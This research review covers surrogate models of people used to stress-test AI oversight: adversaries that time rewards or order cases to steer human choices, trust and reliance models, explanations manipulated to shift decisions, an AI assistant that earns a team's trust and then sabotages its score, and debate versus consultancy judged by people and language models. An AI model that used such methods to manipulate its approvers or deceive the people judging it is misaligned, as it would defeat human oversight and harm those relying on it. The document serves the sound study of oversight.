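A ratio of 1 means the surrogate predicted the size of the effect exactly, and a ratio of 0 means people were unaffected. For the rehearsal with Q-learners, the same calculation gives 23.4/23.8, or 0.98. Leaving out the baseline would overstate the human result, giving 70/76.4, or 0.92.

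The 50% baseline is an assumption, because Dezfouli and colleagues did not run a comparison group with randomly timed rewards. However, changing the baseline slightly makes little difference to the ratio. It would be 0.77 if the true baseline were 48% for both people and the network, and 0.74 if it were 52%.

The adversary influenced people less than it influenced the network. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the people who supplied the data may have differed from those who took the test. Another possible reason is covariate shift, because the network learned from ordinary sessions and the adversary produced unusual ones. The search procedure is unlikely to be the cause, since it lost almost no effectiveness in the rehearsal, where the network had plenty of data from a simple learner.

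In simulations, the adversary worked mainly by timing rewards so that people would see those for the target square and miss those for the other. Choosing the target was therefore a fairly sensible response to what participants had seen. The feedback was accurate but unrepresentative, much like the experience of an approver who has so far seen risky commands turn out well.

### Rare signals

The second game is closer to an approver's job. On each of 350 trials, participants saw either a common symbol, which meant they should press the space bar, or a rare one (10% of trials), which meant they should not. Psychologists call this a go/no-go task and use it to study how well people hold back a habitual response.

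Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a network to data from 770 people who had seen the symbols in random order. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, not the number of rare ones, and it was open-loop, meaning it received no information about people's responses. The 139 people who received its sequences made an average of 11.7 errors, 23% more than the 9.5 in the random condition. They note that the task is so simple that any significant change is an achievement.

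The analysis left out everyone with 32 or more errors. This could have hidden part of the effect, because the average omits anyone the adversary's sequence pushed over that limit. The cutoff also removed the least accurate participants, who would be the biggest concern in an oversight role. On the other hand, the researchers collected the random-order data before the adversarial data, so differences between the two groups of volunteers may explain some of the gap. Randomly assigning people to the two conditions at the same time would have ruled this out.

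The error count also combines pressing the bar at a rare symbol, which resembles approving a dangerous command, with failing to press it at a common symbol, which resembles blocking a harmless command. An oversight test would have to count these mistakes separately because their consequences are so different.

### A game of trust

In the third game, an investor receives 20 units in each of ten rounds and sends any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee returns as much as they like. If the investor sends x and gets back r, the investor ends the round with 20 − x + r and the trustee with 3x − r.

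People played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues fit the network to data from 232 people whose trustee made random repayments. They then trained two closed-loop adversaries, one to earn as much as possible and one to make the two players' total earnings equal.

With 209 new participants, the selfish adversary earned significantly more than the random trustee. The fairness adversary played with 155 others and left a significantly smaller gap between the two players' earnings than the random trustee or the selfish adversary. Both adversaries did slightly worse with people than with the network.

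Random repayment is an easy baseline for the selfish adversary to beat. On average, a random trustee gives back half of what it receives, so a trustee that never repaid anything would earn more unless people responded by cutting their investments by more than half. The experiment shows that the adversary's strategy worked on people, but a simple hand-written rule might have worked just as well.

The fairness result is harder to explain away. If the investor invests x and the trustee repays r, their earnings in a round are equal when 20 − x + r = 3x − r, or r = 2x − 10. An investment of 10 therefore requires a repayment of 10, a third of the tripled amount. For investments below 5, the required repayment is negative, so the trustee cannot make that round fair. To even out the totals, the adversary had to get cautious people to invest more, and it learned to do this from the network alone.

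This also means that a designer could reverse the search's objective, from finding failures to finding an order of cases or a timing of feedback that makes overseers more accurate.

### The wrong surrogate finds the wrong weakness

Dezfouli and colleagues trained two adversaries for the two-option game, one on a network that imitated Q-learners and one on a network that imitated people. In simulation, they also tested each adversary on the other network. The table shows how often each network chose the target.

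| Adversary trained on | Q-learner network | Human-fitted network |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learner network | 73.8% | 58.1% |
| Human-fitted network | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary lost most of its effect when tested on the other's network. The adversary built for Q-learners kept 8.1 of a possible 26.4 points (31%) on the human-fitted network. The adversary built for people kept 5.2 of a possible 23.8 points (22%) on the Q-learner network.

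A designer who used only the Q-learner as a surrogate would have predicted a bias of almost 74% from the search, but a test on people would probably have shown a bias closer to 58%. The designer might then have concluded that people are fairly hard to influence in this game, even though a different schedule produces a bias of 70% in them.

The 58.1% is a prediction, since nobody tested the Q-learner's adversary on people. Dezfouli and colleagues also took the Q-learner's parameters from an earlier paper instead of fitting them to the 484 participants. A Q-learner fitted to those people might have been a better guide, so the comparison doesn't show that small cognitive models are unsuitable in general.

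In the earlier paper, *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) found the same pattern with two small models. They used the same game and looked for fixed reward schedules that would influence a Q-learner. A schedule optimised for the Q-learner brought it to 64%. The simple rule of putting all the target's rewards first and the other option's last gave 55%. A schedule optimised for CATIE, a different model of human choice, gave 53%, slightly less than the simple rule. When the schedules could adapt to the learner's choices, the Q-learner's own schedule reached 70% and CATIE's 52%.

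*Learning to Lie* (2025) offers some evidence from real people. It tested teams working with an AI assistant that helped in good faith for ten rounds and then tried to lower the team's score for fifteen. In 13 teams, the assistant's strategy came from a model learned from data, and scores fell significantly below the level predicted from the first ten rounds. In the other 12, the strategy came from a hand-specified cognitive model, and the drop was not significant (p = 0.12). The difference between the two groups was significant, but 25 teams are too few to estimate precisely how much the choice of model matters.

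Dan and Loewenstein propose using this sensitivity to compare models of human choice. Researchers would optimise a schedule on each model and see which schedule influences people most, rather than measure how well each model predicts recorded choices. This also tests how a model behaves over a whole session, where Namazova and colleagues found Centaur lacking.

### The Choice Engineering Competition

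Dan and Loewenstein organised the Choice Engineering Competition to make this comparison. Entrants designed reward schedules for the same two-option game, with 100 choices, 25 rewards on each side and one cent per reward. They could base a schedule on a quantitative model, which the organisers call choice engineering, or on psychological principles and intuition, which they call choice architecture. The organisers tested the schedules on 3,521 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, giving each person one schedule and assigning more people to the schedules that were doing well.

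The competition had two tracks. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole reward schedule in advance. About 6 × 10^46 schedules meet the rules, far too many to try one by one even on a model. In the dynamic track, entrants submitted a program that set each trial's rewards based on the person's earlier choices.

Published accounts of the competition appear to name two different winners. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, report that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, a press release about the study, the most effective schedule used CATIE, which stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration. Ori Plonsky, one of the study's three authors, designed that model with Ido Erev. (The original announcement had said that winners might be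 invited to co-author the paper, so his authorship isn't necessarily a conflict of interest.)

However, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their own entry beat every other one in either track. They built this dynamic program, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), on a psychological hunch that people are attracted to regular patterns even when following them brings no extra reward. The 262 people who played against it chose the target 69.8% of the time.

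The most likely explanation is that the organisers' claim concerns the static track. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues say that an earlier preprint by the organisers, from 2023, covered only that track. The two versions of RaCaS scored 70.4% and 69.2%, beating the leading static schedule by 3 to 8 and 2 to 7 percentage points respectively (95% confidence intervals), which implies that the static schedule scored about 65%. If so, a quantitative model came first among static schedules and an intuitive program came first overall.

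CATIE succeeded with people even though it had done badly in the earlier simulations. Anyone who had screened the entries with a Q-learner might have ranked a CATIE schedule below the simple rule of putting the target's rewards first, and so rejected one of the strongest approaches.

### Do fitted models beat good intuition?

Among adaptive programs, the adversary of Dezfouli and colleagues and RaCaS have performed about equally well so far, reaching 70% and 69.8%, but different teams tested them on separate samples. RaCaS's average shift of 19.8 points was 1.16 times the standard deviation between people, which was therefore about 17 points. If the standard deviation was similar among the 157 participants of Dezfouli and colleagues, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so either program could be slightly better.

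With the same standard deviation, an average of 70% from 157 people would be accurate to within about 2.7 points. The transfer ratio could therefore plausibly lie between roughly 0.66 and 0.86, even if the network's own figure is exact.

*Behind RaCaS*, a blog post about the project, reports that the team's best fixed schedule also came close, reaching about 64%, which was not significantly different from the winner. That schedule too was based on intuition, including the idea that people rarely switch right after a reward.

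In a different kind of task, a sequence chosen using a fitted model did work better than an expert's. In research on chemistry teaching described by the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a computer searched for a good order of practice problems by teaching a model of a learner. People online then learned more from the sequence that had worked best on the model than from a random one or one written by a specialist in both chemistry and perceptual learning. Ordering practice problems may be harder to do by intuition than choosing when a square pays a cent.

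RaCaS also drew on more than intuition. The team had watched colleagues click through hundreds of trials and noticed how often they said they had worked out the logic, then refined the program with further laboratory tests. So the comparison is between a network fitted to 484 people's choices and a few researchers who observed people closely and asked what they were thinking.

A fitted model is useful for stress-testing because it gives a numerical prediction in advance. The network predicted 76.4%, so the test on people could show how far off that was. The idea behind RaCaS implied only that people would favour the regular side. Researchers can also use a model to search tasks too new for anyone to have useful intuitions about, as many oversight protocols are.

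Intuition can supply ideas that a model leaves out. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete because they don't account for the appeal of regularity. The Q-learner's equations don't include it. A recurrent network could learn it, but only if the sessions it was trained on contained enough regular patterns for people to respond to. A sensible stress test would therefore include conditions that experienced overseers consider risky as well as those the search finds.

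*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) similarly uses surrogates to develop psychological theories. It describes an automated system that designed experiments, ran them on Centaur and revised its theories to fit the results. The researchers then tested the theories on people's choices in ten experiments that had not been used in the search. They conclude that an imperfect simulator can widen the range of theories considered, as long as researchers use human data to judge which ones are right.

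### How far these games are from oversight

None of the participants in the three games or the competition supervised an AI system. They clicked squares, pressed a key or divided small sums of money. The squares and symbols had no content to evaluate, whereas an approver has to read a command and work out what it would do.

The stakes were also tiny. In the RaCaS sessions, people who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while everyone else averaged 24.6. Being led towards one side therefore cost about three cents, which is hardly enough to make anyone suspicious. Approvers who could lose their own files might notice a pattern sooner, although they would also have far more to read.

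A session of 100 or 350 quick trials can show how recent feedback changes the next choice, but it also can't show what happens to an approver over several months. In the go/no-go task, one trial in ten called for restraint. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a session of that length would include far too few of them for their order to matter much. It would then be more useful to vary the timing of false alarms and harmless approvals.

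We therefore cannot use the transfer ratio of 0.76 to estimate how far a predicted oversight failure would carry over to people. Weaknesses found in other kinds of model transfer much less well. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* found that small changes to images, designed to fool image-recognition networks, also affect how people classify the images, but far less than they affect the networks. Those networks had learned to label pictures, whereas the networks in the three games had learned to imitate people doing the same task that the researchers later tested. Few oversight protocols have comparable records of people doing the task.

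CSIRO (2021), the Australian national science agency where Dezfouli worked, quotes him describing the research as "theoretical". He hoped it would help people detect and avoid patterns that could be misused. The most useful result for oversight may be the modest one from the go/no-go task, where an adversary with no information about the individual participants still found an order of events that made them less accurate. This is useful because a protocol can change the order in which an approver sees requests.

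## Can models predict when people will rely on AI advice?

Models can predict the general pattern of reliance, but they are much less accurate about individuals and the size of an effect. A reliance model estimates the probability that a person will follow an AI's advice, given how the AI has performed so far, how sure the person is of their own answer, and any explanation shown with the advice. Deciding whether to follow advice is closer to an overseer's job than choosing between two squares, because the person has to judge the AI's recommendation.

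### Trust and reliance

Many studies ask people how much they trust an AI instead of recording what they do with its advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of dermatologists, distinguishes trust, the belief that the system is reliable, from reliance, the use of its recommendations. It defines appropriate reliance as use that matches the AI's accuracy.

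People can trust a recommendation less and still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 fictional cases each, with an AI recommendation that was wrong in 11 of them. The clinicians trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. A surrogate that treated lower trust as rejection would have made these clinicians look safer than they were.

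The overall acceptance rate isn't enough either. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) separates how much advice people take from how well they tell good advice from bad. For a question with two possible answers, it gives the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser as:

accuracy = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

Here p_H and p_AI are the chances that the person and the AI are right on their own. HR is how often a person who is wrong takes correct advice, and FAR is how often a person who is right takes wrong advice. The formula assumes that the person and the AI make errors independently.

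Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. If the reviewer accepts the AI's advice in half of all disagreements, regardless of who is right, accuracy is 0.56 + 0.07 + 0.12, or 75%. A second reviewer also accepts the advice in half of disagreements, but accepts 70% of the correct advice and only 16% of the wrong advice, and so reaches 85%. A surrogate fitted only to the acceptance rate couldn't distinguish the two reviewers.

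### The Beta trust model

The simplest widely used model predicts trust from the AI's record. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust as a number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta distribution, a family of probability distributions on that range. In a common version, a person who has seen n_s successes and n_f failures has

trust ~ Beta(1 + w_s × n_s, 1 + w_f × n_f)

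The weights w_s and w_f set how strongly the person reacts to a success and to a failure. The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both:

mean trust = (1 + w_s × n_s) / (2 + w_s × n_s + w_f × n_f)

Before any experience, the mean is 0.5. With both weights at 1, eight successes and two failures give 9/12, or 0.75. If a failure counts three times as much as a success, the same record gives 9/16, or 0.56.

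That difference persists with more experience. As the number of cases grows, mean trust approaches r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f), where r is the AI's true success rate. For an AI that is right 80% of the time, mean trust approaches 0.80 for someone with equal weights and 0.57 for someone with a failure weight of 3.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats, with help from an imperfect automatic detector. Participants rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. For each person, the researchers estimated typical parameter values from the other 38 and adjusted them using that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The average error in predicted trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. For most people, the detector's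 failures had more weight than its successes.

More frequent ratings reduced the error, which was 0.059 with a new rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. A simulated overseer has no real person whose ratings could correct the predictions, so errors in a stress test are likely to be larger than these.

The model also fit some people better than others. Guo and Yang found one group whose trust swung in ways the model didn't capture, and another whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four participants almost always reported very low trust. For people like them, the AI's record is almost no help in predicting trust.

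### What the record leaves out

The Beta formula uses only the numbers of successes and failures, so their order doesn't affect the final result. The Q-learner described earlier gives more weight to recent outcomes. The table compares the two, with the Q-learner starting from 0 and using a learning rate of 0.3.

| Order of outcomes | Beta model, equal weights | Beta model, failure weight 3 | Q-learner |
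|---|---|---|---|
| Eight successes, then two failures | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Two failures, then eight successes | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.94 |

An adversary that could only reorder the cases could not change the Beta model's final trust. This would not show that order has no effect on people, whose behaviour did depend on it in the experiments of Dezfouli and colleagues.

The formula also adjusts slowly when an AI changes. With equal weights, a first failure lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.33, but after 80 successes and 20 failures, another failure lowers it by less than 0.01. This fits the finding that trust stabilizes with experience, but it would poorly describe a reviewer who hears that the AI had a major update yesterday. Guo and Yang also assume that the AI's ability stays constant and that people learn at once whether it succeeded, whereas in real oversight they may learn this months later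 or never.

It is uncertain how much recency matters. *Learning to Lie*, the team experiment mentioned earlier, varied how many past rounds its models took into account, and the models' accuracy hardly changed. But the game had only 25 rounds, so even the earliest ones were fairly recent.

The models also omit task difficulty, which would be hard to add. Teams in *Learning to Lie* relied on the AI more when the questions were hard. Clinicians in the study by Choudhury and colleagues trusted the AI about half a point less on cases they considered harder to diagnose. These studies measured different things, reliance and trust, but a designer still couldn't safely assume even the direction of difficulty's effect for a new task.

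Nor does the formula include the person's own ability or the effort of working without the AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives a simple rule for both. If a correct decision earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and solving the task alone takes effort worth λ, a rational person accepts the advice when

p_AI ≥ p_H − λ / (γ + β)

With γ and β both 1 and λ at 0.2, someone who would be right 85% of the time alone will accept advice from any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. At 75%, the saved effort exactly offsets the lost accuracy, and above that, accepting is the better choice. One could model a tired reviewer by raising λ and a better-paid one by raising γ. The rule assumes that people know both success rates, but they usually have to guess them.

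### Confidence and hesitation

People who are sure of their own answer are less likely to switch to the AI's. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people, who had rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. Someone with a 50% chance of switching would have about a 37% chance if they were one point more confident.

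A much larger experiment seems to contradict this, because its most confident participants revised their estimates most when an AI disagreed with them. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 people saw 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that the person in each was over 21. They could revise each estimate after an AI labelled the face "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21". When the AI contradicted people who had given a probability of 10% or less, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When it contradicted people who were close to 50%, their estimates moved by only about 8 points.

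The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Someone whose estimate of the chance that a face is 21 or older rises from 2.5% to 32% has changed their mind a lot but still thinks the face is under 21. If the estimate rises from 45% to 53%, the change is small but the person now agrees with the AI. An approver can only permit or refuse, so a surrogate for one has to predict when a person's estimate crosses 50%. For a surrogate for a rater who gives scores, the size of the change matters more.

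The experiment also shows why Bayes' rule can be a bad starting point for a surrogate. Suppose the AI's message is three times as likely if the person is over 21 as if they aren't. Bayes' rule would then raise an estimate of 2.5% to only 7%, but one of 45% to 71%. People did roughly the reverse, changing low estimates more than middling ones. When Kovach and colleagues compared three models on held-out data, the largest errors came from a flexible version of Grether's rule, the generalisation of Bayes' rule introduced earlier.

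One of the two better models assumes that people find the closest belief that agrees with the advice and move part of the way towards it. If the AI says "more likely over 21", someone who put the chance of that at 10% and goes halfway to 50% ends up at 30%, while someone already at 70% stays there. Real people also changed little when the AI agreed with them. Those at 90% or more moved their estimate by less than one percentage point on average.

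Kovach and colleagues told half of the participants how accurate the AI was, and this made little difference to how they revised their estimates. A surrogate that reacted strongly to a stated accuracy figure would mispredict how people behave on this task. Participants were right 62% of the time before the advice and 66% after it. The AI was right 76% of the time, so most participants would have done better to copy it.

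A surrogate fitted only to people's choices can miss signs of caution that appear in their response times. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked online participants, who were not medical professionals, to accept or reject advice about whether X-rays showed a fracture. The 46 people in the first experiment accepted advice labelled as coming from an AI about as often as advice labelled as coming from other participants, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI advice. The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for accepting and for rejecting builds up over time, and the person responds when either reaches a threshold. The threshold was higher for AI advice, but the evidence built up equally fast, which suggests that participants were more cautious with the AI's advice rather than that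 they believed the AI was worse.

### Two models of trust in a team

*Learning to Lie* compares a Beta model with a neural network on the same task. Twenty-five teams of three students each played 25 rounds of a trivia game. In each round, the players answered alone, saw the AI assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided points among themselves and the AI. The team earned the points it had given to whoever was right, so the AI's share directly measures how much the team relied on it.

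The cognitive surrogate computes a Beta trust value for each player and the AI, then scales the values to sum to 1. If someone's trust is 0.75 in the AI and 0.5 in each of the three players, including themselves, the AI gets 0.75/2.25, or a third of their points. The neural surrogate is a small network that receives the round number, each member's average over the last five rounds, and who is right in the current round.

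The researchers tested both surrogates on teams they had not used for fitting. The neural surrogate predicted the division of points and the team's score better than the cognitive one. The cognitive surrogate predicted the division of points worse than a rule that gives everyone an equal share, so it was a weak example of a cognitive model.

The neural surrogate's inputs also included who was right in the current round, which the researchers used as a stand-in for confidence because people who know the answer tend to be surer of it. The Beta model had only the past record, so part of the gap may come from the extra information rather than the network's flexibility.

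The teams' loss from unreliable advice in the last fifteen rounds was significant with the neural surrogate but not with the cognitive one. A more faithful surrogate may therefore reveal larger weaknesses, which is consistent with the simulations by Dezfouli and colleagues.

However, the two searches also differed in objective and planning horizon. The search with the neural surrogate optimized for a low team score and looked five rounds ahead. The search with the cognitive surrogate optimized for a large gap between the team's expected scores with and without the AI, included an extra penalty term, and planned to the end of the game. A longer horizon should help if the surrogate is accurate, but an inaccurate surrogate's errors can build up over the rounds. To isolate the effect of fidelity, researchers would have to give both searches the same objective and horizon.

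There was also no comparison with teams that received equally unreliable advice produced without a surrogate. A team will lose points if its assistant is wrong more often, however the advice is produced, so the loss doesn't show how much the modelling contributed.

### Language models in the players' place

The researchers also replayed the recorded games to four language models from 2024 and 2025. In each round, a model saw who had been right before, the current answers and the players' chat, then divided 100 points. Because the players' points had no effect on later rounds, recordings tested the models as well as live games would have.

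DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams, and the other three models scored slightly lower. All four did significantly worse in the rounds with unreliable advice, as people had. The researchers tested one model with and without access to the chat, and it scored higher with access. A longer record of past results made little difference.

The replay shows that language models with the same information can reach similar totals and losses, but not that they would be good surrogates for the players. Two players can earn the same total while trusting the AI in quite different rounds. The models could also read the chat, which contained much of the human reasoning, and a new protocol would have no human conversation to read.

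The instructions also differed. The models were warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose and told to look out for it, while the students didn't know that the assistant could turn against them. This difference makes the models' losses more striking but their similarity to people harder to interpret.

### Adding explanations

Many AI systems explain their recommendations, often by scoring how much each feature of the case contributed. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), Li and Yin trained a two-layer neural network to predict a person's final decision from four inputs: the features of the case, the AI's recommendation, the explanation scores, and each feature multiplied by its score. The last input lets the network account for people paying more attention to the features that the explanation highlights.

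They collected 15 decisions per person on four tasks and measured accuracy by cross-validation.

| Task | People | Accuracy of the AI | Accuracy of the model of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person's income above $50,000? | 78 | 76% | 74% |
| Will this defendant reoffend? | 80 | 62% | 79% |
| Is this text biased? | 72 | 79% | 65% |
| Is this text toxic? | 42 | 86% | 76% |

These figures are hard to judge without knowing how often people agreed with the AI. If they usually did, a model that always predicted agreement could score well without learning anything about explanations.

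Tests on new participants provide stronger evidence. Explanations altered with the help of the model shifted people's decisions in most of the tasks, and people generally rated them no differently from ordinary explanations. When Li and Yin used the same method to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice, accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks. The model for biased text predicted only 65% of individual decisions correctly but still produced significant shifts in both experiments, so modest accuracy on single choices can evidently be enough to find an effect on the average.

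The model treats every decision as if it were the person's first, so it doesn't account for the AI's track record, which is the Beta model's only input. An overseer sees both the track record and the explanation, so a surrogate overseer would need to combine them.

### Do the models work for professionals?

In the most detailed test so far, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from past patients, with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of disease (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they moved their own towards them, but on average became no more accurate.

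To find out why, the researchers fitted Grether's rule to the 68 radiologists who had read the same cases both ways. The best-fitting version had an exponent of 0.88 on the radiologist's own odds and 0.26 on the AI's evidence. Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 20%, and the AI's evidence alone would multiply the odds of disease by nine. Bayes' rule would give a probability of 69% if the two sources were independent, while the fitted rule gives 34%.

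In the fitted model, radiologists give the AI too little weight and also count some evidence twice. They look at the same image as the AI, so a shadow that both notice is one piece of evidence, not two. Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI's help sometimes did harm, because it would still move the radiologists' estimates in the right direction, only too little. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, their estimates rose on average, although combining the two correctly would have lowered them. Of the three versions of the model that Agarwal and colleagues compared in detail, only the one with both errors reproduced this.

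The model was less good at predicting the size of the effects. Where the theory says AI help should improve the estimates, the average error fell by 0.095, but the model implied a fall of 0.018. Where the theory says help should do harm, the error rose by 0.042, but the model implied a rise of 0.023. The model was also fitted to data from these same radiologists, so predicting new ones would be a harder test. A designer could use such a model to choose which cases to test with people, but it would understate how much AI help changes the error in those cases.

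Grether's rule came last in the study that used photographs of faces but did well in the radiologists' study. The most obvious explanation is that the radiologists saw the advice as a probability, while the other participants saw only a phrase. The radiologists' study didn't include the two rules that did better with the faces, so those rules might fit professionals too.

Radiologists also differ in how much they gain from AI help. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) reanalysed data from the same 227 people and found larger gains among those who were less accurate on their own and those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely (better calibration). Accuracy alone was a weak predictor (p = 0.052) but became a clearer one when the analysis included calibration. The effects are small, at 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for a typical difference between radiologists,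 but the average gain on this measure was only 0.5 points. A surrogate that varied people's skill but gave them all the same confidence would miss some of this variation.

All of these professionals knew they were in a study. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI in their daily work to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Their rate of disagreement with the AI fell sharply soon after its introduction and then levelled off, with lasting differences between individuals. The fall could mean that they had learned when the AI was right or that they had stopped checking. A reliance model fitted to their rate of agreement would predict the same behaviour in both cases, even though radiologists who had stopped checking would be more likely to accept the AI's mistakes.

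## Can language models stand in for human raters and judges?

Language models can help rank oversight protocols, but they are poor at predicting how much better one protocol is than another or which cases people will get wrong. In most experiments that used both, people and language models did better under the same protocol. However, they often made mistakes on different cases, which is a problem for stress tests, since these are meant to find mistakes.

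Researchers use models as judges mainly because human judging is slow. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), people judged disputed claims about Covid-19 in sessions of about eleven minutes. By the usual statistical conventions, detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% takes about 350 sessions per protocol, so comparing three protocols would take nearly 200 hours. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared six protocols on nine tasks using about five million model calls and no human participants.

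The judge in such a test is usually a weaker model than the one it supervises. This imitates the situation researchers worry about, where a person has to supervise an AI system that knows more than they do.

### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

Most of these experiments compare debate with two other protocols. In debate, two AI advocates argue against each other and the judge chooses between them. In consultancy, a single strong model argues for one answer while the judge asks it questions. In direct question answering, the judge sees the question and the possible answers and gets no help.

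Researchers normally assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one the other half. If the judge accepts a correct consultant's answer with probability c and an incorrect consultant's answer with probability w, then

accuracy = ½ × c + ½ × (1 − w)

A judge who believes every consultant (c = w = 1) scores 50%, the same as flipping a coin. In Rahman and colleagues' sessions, people sided with a correct consultant about 84% of the time and with an incorrect one about 63% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 60%.

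In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) call consultancy a worst-case version of training on human feedback. If raters can't tell a true answer from a convincing false one, such training teaches the model to be convincing. In consultancy, researchers sometimes assign the consultant a wrong answer to defend, so they can measure how often a judge would reward a convincing falsehood. This also gives consultancy the same starting odds as debate, where one side is always wrong.

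Kenton and colleagues concede that consultancy is an easy protocol to beat, because a real AI system isn't wrong half the time. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given anyway. On questions where judge and consultant had the same information, the consultant chose correctly 84% of the time. Judges found its right and wrong choices equally convincing, so they added almost nothing to its own accuracy. In the matching version of debate, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, although they also rejected more correct ones.

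*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also uses a consultant that does not have to defend a falsehood. According to Carro and colleagues, that study found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### What the model judges found

Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions from each of their nine tasks, which included reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science and questions about images. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. Four models served as judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5.

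Debate beat consultancy on every task. How debate compared with direct answering depended on the judge and on whether the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't read.

| Judge | Debate against direct answering, judge lacks the article | Debate against direct answering, same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
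| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When the judge lacks the article, the debaters supply facts it can't get otherwise, and every judge except the weakest could use them. Giving the judge the article worked even better. When the judge and debaters have the same information, a debate can only add reasoning. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow that reasoning, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging a debate between two copies of itself, one of which was defending a wrong answer.

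Models also make it easier to vary the details of an experiment, because with people, each variation would have required a new group of participants. Cutting the debate from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and neither did letting one debater see the other's latest argument before replying. Asking the judge to reason step by step before answering either made no difference or lowered its accuracy.

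Kenton and colleagues suspect that their language-model judges understate the value of debate, because developers train models mostly to answer questions directly rather than to judge an argument between two others. This hypothesis is about the model judges rather than debate itself, and only a comparison with human judges can test it.

### Do people rank the protocols in the same order?

Three studies put both people and models in the judge's seat. The table gives their accuracy, rounded to whole percentages.

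| Subject | Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction stories | People | 78% | 88% | 10 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 76% | 22 |
| Covid-19 claims | People | 60% | 70% | 10 |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 71% | 19 |
| Little-known science and technology | People | 49% | 58% | 9 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 79% | 2 |

The figures for stories come from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, in which the debaters could quote from the story but the judges couldn't read it. Debate did better in every row, although the difference for Claude Sonnet 4 could easily be due to chance.

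The size of debate's lead over consultancy differed between model and human judges. For the stories and the Covid-19 claims, the lead was about twice as large with a model judge as with people, giving transfer ratios of 10/22, or 0.45, and about 0.5. For the science topics, the lead was much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge than with people.

The experiment with stories also included direct answering, which shows where the exaggeration came from. Without help, people were right 60% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 48%. Debate improved both by 28 points, while consultancy improved people by 18 points and the model by only 6. Using the model as a stand-in for people would therefore have predicted the benefit of debate very well but badly underestimated how much people can gain from a single, possibly dishonest adviser. This may be because people ask better questions, but the experiment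 can't confirm that, since the human and model judges also differed in whether they questioned the consultant themselves.

Results depend on the debaters as well as the judge. Michael and colleagues used human judges and recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. The judges' accuracy was 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy, but the difference disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at deceiving as a consultant or at arguing as a debater. Their error analysis of the human sessions fits this explanation. In consultancies, 52% of the judges' errors came from the consultant hiding relevant evidence, and in debates, 46% came from the honest debater missing an argument or a piece of evidence. More skill would help consultants hide evidence and help honest debaters miss less.

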